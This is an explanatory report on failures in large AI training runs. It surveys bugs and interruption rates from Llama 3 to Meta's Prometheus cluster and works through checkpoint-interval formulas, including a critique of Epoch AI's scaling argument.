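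Some bugs don't force a restart. Marin's earlier 8-billion-parameter model trained for about 2.7 trillion tokens with the wrong settings for encoding word positions. The team corrected them during the run and saw only a brief spike in the loss. The team also got a running average of the weights backwards, which made it almost identical to the latest weights. They used this average only for evaluation, so the mistake didn't affect training.

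### Training on new accelerators

Bugs are harder to find when few people have used the hardware. *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research report, describes training on 2,048 new accelerators, chips that do the same job as GPUs. Many faults had no clear error code. In four months, the team found numerical errors in code that the vendor or the team itself had written for several basic operations, including attention (which lets the model relate tokens), matrix multiplication and normalization.

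The team also listed three failures with the time each took. SmolLM3's seed bug is included for comparison:

| Cause | Days to diagnose | Days of training lost |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical bug in the attention code | 4 | 0.03 |
| Poor choice of activation ratio and weight decay | 11 | 0.4 |
| Poor starting weights in the feed-forward layers | 14 | 15 |
| SmolLM3: same random seed on two GPUs | 1 or less | 2.2 |

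The attention bug wasted only about 43 minutes of training but took four days to find. The next two rows are design mistakes rather than bugs, but on new hardware the engineers couldn't easily tell whether the design or the software was at fault. Some design mistakes also went unnoticed for tens of thousands of steps before the loss diverged.

To separate the two kinds of problem, the team began testing each component before training. It ran the component on both the new accelerators and established ones, then compared the results after 10 optimizer steps using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity was 0.9998 for the attention component's outputs but only 0.58 for its gradients and 0.16 for its updated weights, so checking the outputs alone would have missed the problem.

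After these tests, a 75-day run of a 200-billion-weight model had one stability problem. The engineers noticed an unusual pattern in the sizes of the weights at step 6,000, before the loss would have collapsed around step 30,000.

The machines also improved. At first, the median job on more than 1,440 accelerators ran for only 2.67 hours before failing. Llama 3's training run averaged a similar time between failures on about ten times as many chips. Between March and July 2025, the average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours to about 10 minutes, and the longest uninterrupted job increased from 24 to 80 hours.

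*SIGMA* also reports a 7.9-fold increase in effective use of the cluster, from 12% to 94%. This overstates the effect of better reliability, because 86% of the accelerator time was available in March but jobs apparently used only 13% of it, so most of the increase came from giving idle machines work. Twelve weeks of tuning produced a more impressive gain in MFU, from about 10% to 21%, which is like doubling the number of accelerators, although some of the gain came from larger batches and a slightly different model.

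### Why some bugs appear only at scale

A larger run has more chances to trigger a rare bug. Suppose a bug crashes a full cluster once every 1,000 steps on average. A 100-step test on that cluster would have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If the chance of a crash is proportional to the number of chips, a test on 1% of the cluster would crash only once every 100,000 steps on average.

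Checking a fix also takes a lot of time and compute. The old bug would have had a 5% chance of staying hidden for 3,000 steps, so the engineers need about that many clean steps to be reasonably confident that the fix worked. At 20 seconds per step, this takes almost 17 hours, or 1.7 million GPU-hours on 100,000 GPUs. The team loses little of that if the steps are part of the real run.

Scale includes the planned length of a run and the size of its dataset as well as the number of chips. SmolLM3's storage problem depended on the size of the dataset, and its loader bug appeared on a single server once the planned run was long enough. A one-server test with the real settings would have caught that bug, which a short test on every GPU could have missed.

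Some failures can also appear only in larger models. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes attempts to train a version of AuroraGPT with 80 billion weights. Versions with 2 and 20 billion weights had trained successfully, but the larger one failed within 14 steps with three different optimizers. Foreman blames the limits of BF16 arithmetic in very wide layers. Two months earlier, the team had still listed the cause as an open question. One attempt used about 6,100 node-hours, or 12 hours on 512 servers.

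Testing a larger model doesn't always reveal instability. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial were both stable, so the team left QK-Norm, a normalization step inside attention, out of its 32-billion-parameter model. That model had many loss spikes, which the team considered acceptable because the loss recovered quickly and the model was learning more per unit of computation than smaller ones. After 80,000 steps the spikes became unmanageable. Limiting the size of updates, rebuilding the optimizer's saved state and changing the optimizer didn't solve the problem. Adding QK-Norm ended the spikes, and the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens.

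Software also changes while teams are using it. AuroraGPT's engineers merged outside updates into their training code 46 times in seven weeks. After each update they run 50 steps with fixed random numbers and check that the loss, gradient size and peak memory exactly match an earlier run. This check takes little compute and catches changes in behavior, but it misses bugs that were already in the earlier run or that take more than 50 steps to appear.

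### Did the bugs delay these projects?

SmolLM3's seed bug delayed the run by up to about three days, with 2.2 days of training discarded and at most a day spent searching for the bug. The whole run needed about 24 days, so this was a delay of roughly 13%, not counting the earlier problems with storage and data loading.

The three failures on Microsoft's accelerators could have caused a much longer delay. Diagnosis took 29 days in total, and the lost training amounted to another 15. If none of this time overlapped, the failures took up 44 days, more than half the length of the later 75-day run. But the engineers may have worked on several problems at once or trained other models in the meantime, and the team picked these failures as examples.

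For GPT-4.5, the estimated finish date started about two years away and moved much closer as the engineers fixed problems and improved performance. This is good evidence that engineering affected the schedule, though it doesn't separate bug fixes from ordinary tuning. OpenAI also launched the run with known problems to avoid an unreasonable delay, so much of the debugging happened while the model was training. Tootoonchian said the run was at the edge of what the team could keep up with, and that he most wanted fault tolerance for the next tenfold increase. OpenAI's researchers also said that data was becoming a tighter limit than compute, which neither more chips nor better debugging would fix.

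Marin's training run was less demanding. According to *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), the team mostly worked on other projects while the model trained, and recovery from interruptions was nearly automatic. Google makes the TPU chips that Marin used, so it has a reason to emphasize how smoothly training went. Marin still lost time to bugs, repeating a final phase that made up a sixth of the finished model's training. It was also short of compute, and the team had to move to older chips when newer ones became scarce.

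More compute can make debugging faster. Hugging Face confirmed the seed bug by training two small models, and a team with more spare chips could test more explanations at once and repeat 15 lost days of training more quickly. Extra chips would help less in a case like GPT-4.5's, where somebody had to notice an odd path in the code.

Published accounts leave out the bugs that nobody found. Hugging Face noticed its seed bug because it had saved checkpoints of SmolLM2 for comparison. A team training its first model might have finished the run and blamed the data for a mediocre result. But engineers may choose to write about their most dramatic problems, which would make delays look more common than they are.

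Announcing a run's target in advance makes it harder to hide disappointing results. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that Marin had published a predicted loss of 2.252 for a 129-billion-parameter model before training it, and the finished model had a lower loss. But a predicted loss doesn't show how long the engineers spent debugging. To measure delay, teams would also have to publish a planned finish date and keep a log of what delayed the run.

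## Counts of interruptions from Llama 3 to Prometheus

Accounts of debugging describe what can go wrong in a large run, but not how often runs stop. Several companies have published counts of interruptions since 2024, and Meta's are the most detailed. Between Llama 3 and its newest cluster, Prometheus, Meta got much faster at recovering from interruptions. Interruptions per chip fell at first, then rose again with new hardware.

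### Llama 3 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of those stops, for example to update firmware or change the dataset, and the other 419 were unexpected. Fifty-four days is 1,296 hours, which gives:

16,384 × 1,296 / 419 ≈ 51,000 GPU-hours per unexpected interruption

Including planned stops, the run stopped once every 2.78 hours, or about every 46,000 GPU-hours. Wan and colleagues describe 2.78 hours as the time between hardware failures, but it also covers planned stops and software bugs. Hardware failures alone came about every four hours.

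Faulty GPUs caused the most interruptions, with 148. The paper gives their share as 30.1%, but the counts in its table add up to 419, which makes the share 35%. The same error lowers the paper's figure for all GPU problems to 58.7%. The GPU rows, including GPU memory, add up to 268 interruptions, or 64%.

Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The table rows for GPUs, other server parts and unplanned maintenance add up to 77%, so Meta seems to have left network switches and cables out of its hardware count. Including them would raise the share to 85%.

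Only three of Llama 3's 466 interruptions needed significant manual work, whereas OPT-175B's engineers had restarted their run by hand at least 35 times on a sixteenth as many GPUs. Llama 3 spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, so it lost at most 130 hours, including any repeated work. That is an average of 17 minutes or less per interruption.

Meta achieved this partly by shortening start-up and checkpointing. Its engineers also relied on PyTorch's "flight recorder", which logs recent collective communications. When a run hangs, engineers can use the log to find which exchange got stuck. Training was also stable, with few loss spikes and no divergence that required intervention, so almost none of the trouble resembled OPT-175B's collapsing loss.

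Some losses don't show up in these counts. Training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because higher midday temperatures slowed the GPUs. The run kept training during these slowdowns, so they changed neither the number of interruptions nor the effective training time.

### Twice as many GPUs

Meta later ran a job on about 32,000 GPUs. It was probably training Llama 4 Behemoth, which Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, list as a run on 32,000 H100s. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With the usual eight GPUs in each H100 server, that is:

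8,000 × 24 / 2.3 ≈ 83,000 GPU-hours per interruption

At this rate, a job on 32,000 GPUs stops every 2.6 hours. Meta doubled the number of GPUs while keeping the time between stops almost the same.

Their table of causes lists 678 unexpected interruptions. At 83,000 GPU-hours each, it covers about 57 million GPU-hours, or roughly 74 days, compared with 21 million GPU-hours for the Llama 3 count. Dividing each cause by these totals shows which problems became less common:

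| Cause | Llama 3: stops (share) | 32,000-GPU job: stops (share) | Llama 3, per million GPU-hours | 32,000-GPU job, per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| PCIe devices | not listed | 122 (18.0%) | – | 2.2 |
| Software bugs | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) | 1.6 | 0.6 |
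| Host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Communication timeouts | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Kernel faults and system reboots | not listed | 77 (11.4%) | – | 1.4 |
| Silent data corruption and other numerical faults | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Solid-state disks | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 62 (14.8%) | 20 (2.9%) | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Total | 419 | 678 | 19.7 | 12.0 |

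Interruptions from faulty GPUs fell the most, to about an eighth of their earlier rate. Salpekar and colleagues credit work on specific kinds of failure and a policy of quickly removing GPUs that malfunctioned. Memory problems became the leading cause even though their rate fell by a fifth, because other problems fell faster.

Some of the improvement may come from relabeling. GPUs reported some of the 122 errors counted as interruptions of PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its other parts. Meta might have filed a few of these under "faulty GPU" in 2024. But even if all 122 were counted as "faulty GPU", the rate would still have fallen from 7.0 to 3.0.

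Salpekar and colleagues put the hardware share at 78%, the same as for Llama 3, but the match is a coincidence. Their table gives that total only if host maintenance and system reboots count as hardware. The rows for physical parts and numerical faults add up to 65%, compared with 77% in the Llama 3 table. Some failures are also hard to classify as either hardware or software. A bug in the disks' firmware caused some of the PCIe failures, so a replacement disk with the same firmware could have failed in the same way.

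Stops came 157 minutes apart and effective training time was 95–97%, so the run lost an average of five to eight minutes per stop. One reason the losses were this small is a tool that collects communication records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and identifies the one the others are waiting for. When Meta tested it by injecting about 1,500 faults into jobs on hundreds of GPUs, it identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. The main exception was numerical faults, which took engineers much longer to trace.

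Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or one per 30,000 GPU-hours. That is much worse than one per 83,000 GPU-hours, which would mean a stop every 50 minutes on a cluster that size. Either each GPU failed more often on the larger cluster or the two rates measure different things.

### Runs that people stop on purpose

In Kokolis and colleagues' study of Meta's research clusters, 1,024-GPU jobs averaged about 8,100 GPU-hours per failure, a sixth of Llama 3's figure. Those clusters used older chips, about 24,000 A100s, and ran many different research jobs, while Llama 3 was one long job that Meta could tune for weeks.

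A ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs has almost the same figure for a different reason. Wan and colleagues show 28 separate runs of it in ten days:

1,000 × 240 / 28 ≈ 8,600 GPU-hours per restart

Many of these stops were deliberate. The job's MFU rose over the ten days as engineers improved the code, so frequent stops may be a sign that a job is getting faster. Sometimes the engineers went back several steps and trained them again to check that the new code gave exactly the same loss.

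ByteDance's larger count, 55,365 incidents in three months, can't be converted to a rate per GPU-hour because the sizes and lengths of the jobs are missing. ByteDance also classifies incidents by symptom, while Meta classifies them by cause. GPU memory errors make up only 0.3% of ByteDance's incidents, compared with 17% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions. ByteDance's memory is unlikely to be that much more reliable, so some memory faults were probably recorded as CUDA errors, the largest category. About 26% of the incidents came from overloaded processors, full memory or full disks, which can happen without any hardware being broken.

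Wan and colleagues built ByteRobust to deal with these incidents while allowing people to keep changing the code. ByteRobust holds non-urgent changes until the next failure and applies them then, which avoids a separate stop. It also keeps spare servers ready and can update code without rebuilding the whole software environment. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, these last two measures each made recovery up to about 11 times faster.

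When ByteRobust can't quickly tell which server is at fault, it removes the whole group that contains it. This wastes some healthy servers but shortens the wait for the rest. The paper's abstract reports 97% effective training time for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as "up to 97%", so it may be a peak rather than the average.

Google reported a similar improvement for the first Gemini models in 2023. Goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, was 97% on its largest training job, up from 85% for earlier models, even though the new job used far more chips. Most of the gain came from faster recovery. The goodput figure alone doesn't show whether the chips also failed less often.

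### A small cluster of newer chips

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) is a rare detailed count from a smaller operation. Lablup, a South Korean company that makes software for managing clusters, studied 504 B200 GPUs, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. The cluster was training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, and recorded 17 failures in 55 days:

504 × 1,320 / 17 ≈ 39,000 GPU-hours per failure

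Five of the 17 were errors in NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Memory errors, GPUs that dropped off the system and unreachable servers accounted for two each. One was another kind of GPU error, and the remaining five included cases of slow performance.

With so few events, the true figure could be anywhere from about 24,000 to 67,000 GPU-hours, allowing for chance alone. That range includes Llama 3's 51,000, so the count doesn't show that B200s are less reliable than H100s. The count also leaves out errors in running GPU programs and problems that the GPU driver doesn't report, such as bad network cards and optical cables.

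Counting training sessions gives a rate ten times as high for the same cluster. Lablup's logs contain 224 multi-server training sessions in 73 days, or one for every 3,900 GPU-hours. Some were probably short tests or used only part of the cluster, so this isn't a failure rate either. But each new session means that a person or an automated system started training again, and most of those starts had no matching hardware failure.

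Recovery was much slower than at Meta. Lablup's software retried failed sessions automatically, usually every 11 minutes. It made 73 attempts in 12 series, and four of the series succeeded. Manual recovery worked only 12.5% of the time. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without. Retrying doesn't help while the cause remains, and a few servers caused repeated problems. Three of the 63 accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

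Slow recovery matters less on a small cluster. This one had a failure about every three days, so two hours of downtime per failure took up less than 3% of its time. At the same failure rate per GPU, a run on 16,384 GPUs would stop every 2.4 hours, and if each recovery took two hours, it would spend most of its time recovering.

### Prometheus

Prometheus is a Meta cluster in New Albany, Ohio, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs across several buildings. Meta trained its new frontier model, Muse Wonder, on the cluster's first phase and plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports goodput of more than 85% in pre-training, the main phase of learning from text and other data, and more than 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model improves by making attempts and receiving scores. The MTBI was about 47,000 GPU-hours and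 rose above 54,000 after firmware fixes and other changes.

A second set of figures looks different. According to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Register, Prometheus at first had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs. Over the following year, Meta reduced this to about 11. In GPU-hours:

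8,000 × 24 / 1,000 = 192 GPU-hours per interruption at first

8,000 × 24 / 11 ≈ 17,500 GPU-hours per interruption a year later

At a mean time between interruptions (MTBI) of 47,000 GPU-hours, 8,000 GPUs would have about four interruptions a day. At 54,000 GPU-hours, they would have 3.6. The reported rate is 11, about three times as many.

ServerNews also gives Meta's targets of two interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs and an MTBI of 100,000 GPU-hours. Two a day works out to 96,000 GPU-hours, so the targets are consistent, and a difference in units doesn't seem to explain the mismatch between the current figures. Those figures may come from different dates, or the 11 may cover every job on the cluster while the MTBI covers only the Muse Wonder runs. Prometheus also trains several replicas at once, and the others can continue when one fails, so a fault that stops one replica might count in only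 one of the figures. The MTBI is safer to use because it comes from Meta's own engineers, while the 11 is second-hand.

At the starting figure of 1,000 interruptions a day, a single job on 8,000 GPUs would have stopped every 86 seconds, which is too often to restart it. The count must describe many small jobs or the period when Meta was still getting the machines to work. So the 99% reduction is real progress on a new cluster, but it doesn't mean that large training runs became 99% more reliable.

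Much of the early trouble came from the new rack design. An H100 server connects eight GPUs by NVLink, while a Blackwell rack connects 72, and Prometheus has more than 600,000 of these links. A slight loss of signal quality makes a link drop and reconnect repeatedly. Meta began monitoring the links continuously and stress-testing racks before using them.

### GPUs that wait for a failure

At any moment, 64 of the 72 GPUs in each Prometheus rack are training. The other eight are either spares or failed GPUs awaiting repair. When a working GPU fails, a spare in the same rack takes over. The failure still interrupts training, but the job doesn't lose the whole rack.

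A spare elsewhere in the building would be less useful, because chips that share a layer need the fast links inside the rack. Without spares in the rack, one failure can make all 72 GPUs unusable.

Goodput can exclude GPUs that were never part of the job. Quirk and colleagues, who also work at Meta, use a stricter measure, cluster effective training time, which divides productive GPU time by all GPU time, including that of idle spares. For a cluster of 73,728 GPUs with eight spares in each rack, they calculated 68.5%.

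Spare GPUs within the racks make up 11.1% of that cluster, and spare racks add about 1.4%, leaving 87.5% of the GPUs for training. Since 68.5 / 87.5 is about 78%, the cluster's goodput is 68.5% if the spares are counted and about 78% if they are not.

These results come from a mathematical model. A simulation agreed with the model to within 1%, but the simulation used the same assumptions, so it mainly checks the mathematics. The inputs are plausible, though. Quirk and colleagues assume that a tray with two GPUs fails once every 20,000 hours and the rack itself once every 10,000 hours. Together, these rates give about 38,000 GPU-hours per failure, somewhat worse than Prometheus's reported MTBI. They also assume that detecting a fault takes one minute and restarting takes six.

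The design with spare GPUs in every rack does about 2% more useful work overall. Without those GPUs, the model needs 8.6% of the racks as spares instead of 1.4%, and effective training time is nearly the same, at 68.8%. Idle GPUs also leave more electrical power for the working ones, which then run 3.4% faster.

If Meta's goodput figures for Muse Wonder leave out the eight spare GPUs in each rack of 72, counting them lowers goodput from 85% to 76% in pre-training (0.85 × 64/72) and from 90% to 80% in reinforcement learning. BLOOM kept 32 of its 416 GPUs in reserve (8%), and Lablup's cluster kept three of 63 servers (5%). At Meta's ratio of one spare in nine, a million GPUs would include about 111,000 spares, more than the entire cluster that Salpekar and colleagues studied.

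Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* estimates that companies can end up buying 10–20% more hardware than they need as protection against failures. Google Cloud rents out GPUs, so it has a reason to make owning them look expensive, but Prometheus's extra hardware falls within that range.

### The runs side by side

| Run or cluster | What the count includes | Calculation | GPU-hours per stop |
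|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (A100) | Hardware restarts, partly estimated | 992 × 1,512 / 105 | 14,000 |
| Meta research clusters (A100) | Failures of 1,024-GPU jobs | 1,024 × 7.9 | 8,100 |
| Llama 3 (H100) | Unexpected interruptions | 16,384 × 1,296 / 419 | 51,000 |
| Llama 3 (H100) | All interruptions | 16,384 × 1,296 / 466 | 46,000 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job (H100) | Interruptions, apparently unexpected ones | 8,000 × 24 / 2.3 | 83,000 |
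| ByteDance's 1,000-GPU job | All restarts, including deliberate ones | 1,000 × 240 / 28 | 8,600 |
| Lablup's cluster (B200) | Recorded failures | 504 × 1,320 / 17 | 39,000 |
| Prometheus, Muse Wonder runs (Blackwell) | Meta's MTBI | as reported | 47,000 |
| Prometheus, after later fixes (Blackwell) | Meta's MTBI | as reported | 54,000 |
| Prometheus (Blackwell) | Daily interruptions, second-hand | 8,000 × 24 / 11 | 17,500 |

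The second column explains much of the variation in the last. Llama 3's 51,000 is about six times ByteDance's 8,600, but ByteDance's count of interruptions includes every time an engineer wanted to try new code. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training going through interruptions, uses an even broader definition that includes jobs that are still running but have slowed down and need an operator to adjust something. By that standard, many of the stragglers in ByteDance's records would be interruptions. Google Cloud counts every interruption of a customer's work that its own systems can observe, so its MTBI depends partly on how much those systems can detect.

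Every company in the table also counted its own stops and chose which period to publish. Llama 3's 54 days are only part of its training. "More than 90%" and "more than 85%" are lower bounds and "up to 97%" is an upper bound, so none of them is an average. Lablup was evaluating recovery software that it sells. A cluster that performed badly for its whole life would probably not appear in the table.

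Unexpected interruptions per GPU-hour fell by about 39% from Llama 3 to the 32,000-GPU job. This comparison is the most reliable because both used Meta's systems and similar categories. Most of that improvement disappeared with Prometheus, which is two chip generations after OPT-175B and has an MTBI of 47,000–54,000 GPU-hours, close to Llama 3's. Each hardware generation seems to start out unreliable and improve as engineers find its weak points.

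Counting interruptions per GPU-hour makes the newer chips look less reliable than they are. A Blackwell GPU can do more than twice as much arithmetic per hour as an H100, so a run of a given size needs fewer GPU-hours and stops fewer times. Measured per unit of computation, Prometheus may be more reliable than any of the earlier runs.

Even the improvement per GPU-hour came partly from systems engineering. Meta reduced faulty GPUs eightfold by finding bad ones sooner and no longer using them, not only by getting better ones from the factory.

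Faster recovery probably helped more than the lower interruption rate. With Llama 3's failure rate and recovery time, doubling the GPUs would have doubled the lost time, from at most 10% to at most 20%. Starting from 20%, the lower interruption rate alone would have cut the loss to about 11%, and faster recovery alone would have cut it to 6–9%. With both, Meta lost 3–5%. On 32,000 GPUs, raising the useful share of time from 80% to 96% adds as much useful GPU time as 6,400 more GPUs would at 80%. The gain is smaller if Llama 3's effective training time was well above 90%.

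## Calculating how failures grow with the size of a run

Companies can count interruptions only on clusters they have already built, so engineers use a few short formulas to estimate how often a larger run would fail and how much time it would lose to each failure. The results depend heavily on the inputs. A 2024 analysis put the limit for ordinary synchronous training at about 70 million GPUs, but including its own estimate of recovery time lowers the limit to about 600,000.

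### Time between failures

Suppose each chip fails at random and at a constant rate, on average once every m hours. The chance that one chip survives for t hours is then e^(−t/m). If the chips fail independently, the chance that all N of them survive is e^(−Nt/m). A single chip that failed once every m/N hours would have the same chance, so the average time between failures for the whole run, M, is:

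M = m / N

A run on ten times as many chips fails ten times as often.

In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) applied this to the links between GPUs and network switches. If a link lasts five years (43,800 hours) on average and a cluster has 100,000 links, the first failure comes after an average of 0.438 hours, or about 26 minutes. They also considered double links that last four years on average. The cluster would need half as many, so the first failure would come after an average of 42 minutes, even though each link is less reliable.

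In *MCCL*, Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026) repeat the 26-minute estimate, but the five-year lifetime behind it is illustrative, not measured. Llama 3's network was much more reliable, causing one stop about every 600,000 GPU-hours, or 69 GPU-years.

The law has fit the data well within a single cluster. Kokolis and colleagues found that it matched their failure data for jobs on 32 to about 4,000 GPUs. They projected from this fit that a job would fail every 1.8 hours on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes on 131,072. Llama 3's training run, on 16,384 newer GPUs, averaged one failure every 3.1 hours, so engineers have to measure m again for each kind of hardware.

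Older supercomputers show the same pattern. *A large-scale study of failures in high-performance computing systems* (Schroeder and Gibson) analyzed nine years of records from 22 systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Systems with the same type of hardware had similar failure rates per processor, even though some had eight times as many servers as others.

### How often to save a checkpoint

A run that rarely saves loses a lot of work at each failure, while a run that saves constantly has little time left for training. Let d be the time for which each save holds up training, and t the time between saves. Saving takes up a share d/t of the run. A failure at a random moment destroys half an interval of work on average, and this happens once every M, so repeated work takes up a share t/(2M). The total loss is:

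L(t) = d/t + t/(2M)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The loss is smallest where the derivative, −d/t² + 1/(2M), is zero:

t_best = √(2dM)

L_best = √(2d/M)

At the best interval, saving and repeated work cost the same amount.

Young published this rule in 1974 in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. His example was an IBM mainframe that failed about every 15 hours and took 15 seconds to save a checkpoint, which gave a best interval of 21 minutes. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) refined the rule for machines that fail more often, and engineers now call it the Young–Daly rule.

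Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, which Erben and Erdil wrote for the research group in 2024, applies the rule to Llama 3. The model has 405 billion weights, and a checkpoint stores three numbers of four bytes for each, or 4,860 gigabytes in total. Meta's storage could take in 2 terabytes per second, so a save would need about 2.43 seconds. With M at 3.1 hours, or about 11,100 seconds:

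t_best = √(2 × 2.43 × 11,100) ≈ 232 seconds, or about 4 minutes

Saving: 2.43 / 232 ≈ 1.0%

Repeated work: 232 / (2 × 11,100) ≈ 1.0%

The total is about 2.1% before rounding. Slow saves would waste far more time. Kokolis and colleagues put the time lost to each save on Meta's research clusters at about five minutes. At Llama 3's failure rate, the best interval between saves would then be 43 minutes, and the run would lose 23% of its time. They calculated that a job on 12,000 of their GPUs could reach 90% effective training time only if saves took around 10 seconds or the failure rate fell by about 85%.

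Only the time training spends waiting counts as d. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that a large system may take several minutes to write a checkpoint in the background but pause the computation for only a few seconds.

AI companies use the rule. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-weight model Ling-1T, derives the same square root and reports saving every 48 minutes during training. That interval would be best if, for example, the run failed once a day and each save took 48 seconds.

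The interval doesn't have to be exact. If engineers think M is twice its true value, they leave √2 times too long between saves. Repeated work then rises by 41%, but time spent saving falls by 29%, so the total time lost rises by only 6%.

El-Sayed and Schroeder, in *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice*, tested the rule on about 23,600 real failures from 20 Los Alamos systems. They simulated a job that used every server in a system, with saves that took from 20 seconds to an hour. The failures were not independent and their rate varied, but Young's interval still wasted nearly as little time as the best fixed interval, usually within 2%. Misjudging M by a factor of two added 5–10% to the waste, close to what the formula predicts.

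The assumption that a failure destroys half an interval of work is also fairly safe. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that it holds for any statistical distribution of failures, as long as the failures are unrelated to the timing of the saves. If saving overloads the storage system and crashes the run, each crash can destroy almost a whole interval.

On Lablup's cluster, 23 sessions that ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each, a little under half of the 2.2 hours between saves in one phase of training. Sessions that operators stopped just after a save lost only 3 to 6 minutes, while some unexpected failures destroyed 2 to 3 hours of work.

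### When recovery costs more than saving

The formula so far leaves out R, the time from a failure until the run is training again. A failure every M hours that takes R hours to recover from costs about R/M, so the total loss is roughly:

√(2d/M) + R/M

The first term, for saving and repeated work, grows with the square root of the number of chips, and the second, for recovery, grows in proportion to it. Recovery takes more total time than saving and repeated work combined once R, the time per recovery, exceeds √(2dM), the best interval between saves. This threshold is about 4 minutes for Llama 3. If each GPU fails once every 50,000 hours and saves still take 2.43 seconds, the threshold is 94 seconds on 100,000 GPUs and 30 seconds on a million.

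R/M overstates the loss when failures are very frequent. A failure during recovery cuts that recovery short and starts a new one, so the delays partly overlap. Daly's formula allows for this:

total time / useful time = e^(R/M) × (M/t) × (e^((t+d)/M) − 1)

Even if saves took no time, the useful share of time couldn't exceed e^(−R/M). When M equals R, the simpler formula implies that a run makes no progress, but Daly's gives a useful share of up to 37%, because some gaps between failures are much longer than average. For a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery, Salpekar and colleagues calculated an effective training time of 44%. If the failures came at random, it would be up to 57%.

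Daly compared his formula with simulations, including one of a machine that failed every 15 minutes, took 5 minutes to save its progress and needed 10 minutes to restart. The simpler formula failed completely there, while his closely matched the simulated times. By his formula, 500 hours of work would take about 2,500 hours on that machine.

The table applies Daly's formula to GPUs that fail once every 50,000 hours, with 2.43-second saves at the best interval:

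| GPUs | Time between failures | Lost if recovery is instant | Lost with 1-minute recovery | Lost with 5-minute recovery | Lost with 15-minute recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5% | 8% | 20% | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 16% | 39% | 84% | 99% |

The Llama 3 run lost less than 10% of its time, which is consistent with a recovery time of up to about 15 minutes. Cutting recovery from 15 minutes to 1 minute would save 7% of the time on 16,384 GPUs, while a run on a million GPUs would be possible only with the shorter recovery time.

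### Epoch AI's argument

Epoch AI concluded that hardware failures will not limit AI scaling. It started from Llama 3's failure rate, about one per 50,000 GPU-hours, and the 2.43-second save. It then looked for the number of GPUs at which the time between failures would be as short as a save:

50,000 hours / 2.5 seconds ≈ 72 million GPUs

Epoch AI rounds this to 70 million. It argues that a run could grow larger by keeping its checkpoints in the memory of other GPUs. Copying 4 gigabytes from each GPU to four others would take 0.32 seconds, which raises the limit to about 560 million. Spare servers would replace broken ones.

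The save times are plausible, but failures begin to matter well before a run reaches 70 million GPUs. By Epoch AI's own exact formula, a run of that size would spend only 37% of its time on useful work, even with instant recovery. On a million GPUs, saves to storage and repeated work would already take up 16% of the time. Saving to GPU memory instead would reduce this to 6%, so that part of the argument is sound.

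Nobody would train a model of Llama 3's size on millions of GPUs, so Epoch AI also considered models that grow with the cluster. It used the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per weight, which makes the total computation 120 times the square of the number of weights. The limit was then 94 billion GPUs if total network bandwidth grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs, and 9 sextillion if it grows in proportion.

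Both figures are much too high, because Epoch AI used the cluster's operations per second instead of the total operations in the run, which the rule requires. For 16,384 GPUs, its formula gives a model with about 260 million weights, whereas Llama 3 has 405 billion. Correcting the mistake reduces the lower limit for a 60-day run from 94 billion GPUs to about 41 million. That is still far more than any company plans to build, so the mistake doesn't change the conclusion.

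### Do failures come at a constant rate?

Epoch AI acknowledged that new hardware tends to fail more often, and chose Llama 3 because its cluster was past that early period. The figure is still reasonable, since Prometheus has a similar MTBI on much newer chips.

But failure rates can vary widely around their average. Kokolis and colleagues found that the rate on one of Meta's research clusters ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days over a year. A run on 16,384 GPUs would have stopped every 4.7 hours at the lower rate and every 40 minutes at the higher one. If each recovery took five minutes, recovery alone would have taken up 2% to 12% of the run's time.

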